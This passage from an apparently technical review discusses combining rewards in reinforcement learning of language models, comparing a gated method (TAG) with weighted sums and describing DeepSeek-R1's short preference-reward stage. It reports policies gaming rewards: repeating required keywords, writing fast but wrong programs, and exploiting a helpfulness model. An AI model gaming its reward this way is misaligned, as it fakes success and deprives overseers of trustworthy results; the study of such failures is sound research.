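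TAG doesn't eliminate short wrong answers. They made up 39% of the output of Qwen3-1.7B trained with TAG and the brevity reward, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. The model's accuracy on single attempts was still only slightly lower, at 28% compared with 31%. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4, so TAG needs much less tuning than a weighted sum.

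The conditions also made collapse more likely than it would be in many projects. Training cut answers off at 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model averaged 497, so most of its attempts were probably cut short. Correct answers were therefore rare at the start, which is when small weights are least reliable. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on an easier set with a higher token limit, was right 55% of the time before training. With a brevity reward, the plain sum brought this model to an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, close to TAG's 0.627, while training on correctness alone reached 0.766. With the negative-answer reward, the plain sum still failed, with a pass@4 of 0.075 compared with 0.936 for TAG.

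Results on programming were similar to those on mathematics. With a reward for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds, the Qwen3-4B policy trained on the sum of the rewards wrote fast programs that were often wrong and scored 0.350. TAG scored 0.595, level with training on correctness alone.

### What carries over to rubrics and preference models

None of these runs used a rubric or a preference model, and the team invented the secondary rewards for these experiments. The finding most likely to carry over is that training favours whichever part of a reward is easiest to earn. In the experiments of Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, the policy repeated required keywords and never attempted the word problem. The medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also fit, since naming one more relevant item is easier than making the right clinical decision. Appropriateness in that study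 fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

The problem of vanishing weights is different in a hybrid. Preference scores rarely tie, so a group seldom has just two reward levels, and a rule with a small weight usually has a small effect. But the preference score can become too strong. When all the answers to a prompt get the same rule score, the preference score determines the whole update even if its weight is tiny, as happens with narrow bands in HERO.

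TAG also needs a pass mark for its anchor, a requirement that suits a rule better than a preference score. In the blue-sky example, the word limit can be the anchor, and a sigmoid centred on 2 can convert the preference scores to a range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are then +1.28 for B (the clear answer within the limit), +0.68 for C (the bare one), and −0.98 for both A and D, which are too long. If the preference score is the anchor instead, with a pass mark of 2, A passes and C fails. A's advantage is +0.30 and C's is −0.90, so training encourages an answer that breaks the limit. The right anchor depends on how strict the limit is, as does the right weight in a sum.

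As with any gate, a response that wrongly passes the anchor can also earn the other reward. That would be a serious problem with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, because most of the new credit the policy earned from it late in training was undeserved.

### Limiting how long the preference reward runs

DeepSeek dealt with exploitation of preference models by using them only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. Automatic checks supplied the reward for mathematics, code and logic. The team added general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on the preference signal could lead to reward hacking. The supplement describes a case in which exploiting the helpfulness model harmed complex reasoning.

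The team had already tried to make that model hard to exploit. It learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each in shuffled order. The team dropped pairs with close scores and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall.

Adding a second reward protects only against the kinds of error it checks for. The reward for general prompts was technically a hybrid, because it took the score from a learned helpfulness or safety model and added points for correct format and for reasoning in a single language. Those rules didn't measure whether an answer was good, so they couldn't detect a bad answer that the helpfulness model scored highly.

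The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, says more generally that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training continues. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, the team used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. The final stage still raised chat benchmark scores substantially, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while accuracy on AIME competition problems rose slightly, from 78.1 to 79.8. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from a shared format, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt.

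DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps came from experience with one model and may not suit another. In the medical policies trained on summed rubrics, most of the damage occurred within 50 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the stopping point without outside judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. In their four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the evaluators' rubric scores over training, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. With a weak grader, it showed when real progress had stopped, even though the training reward was still rising. It can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, it kept improving to the end, even though the evaluators preferred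 the original model when they judged without the rubric.
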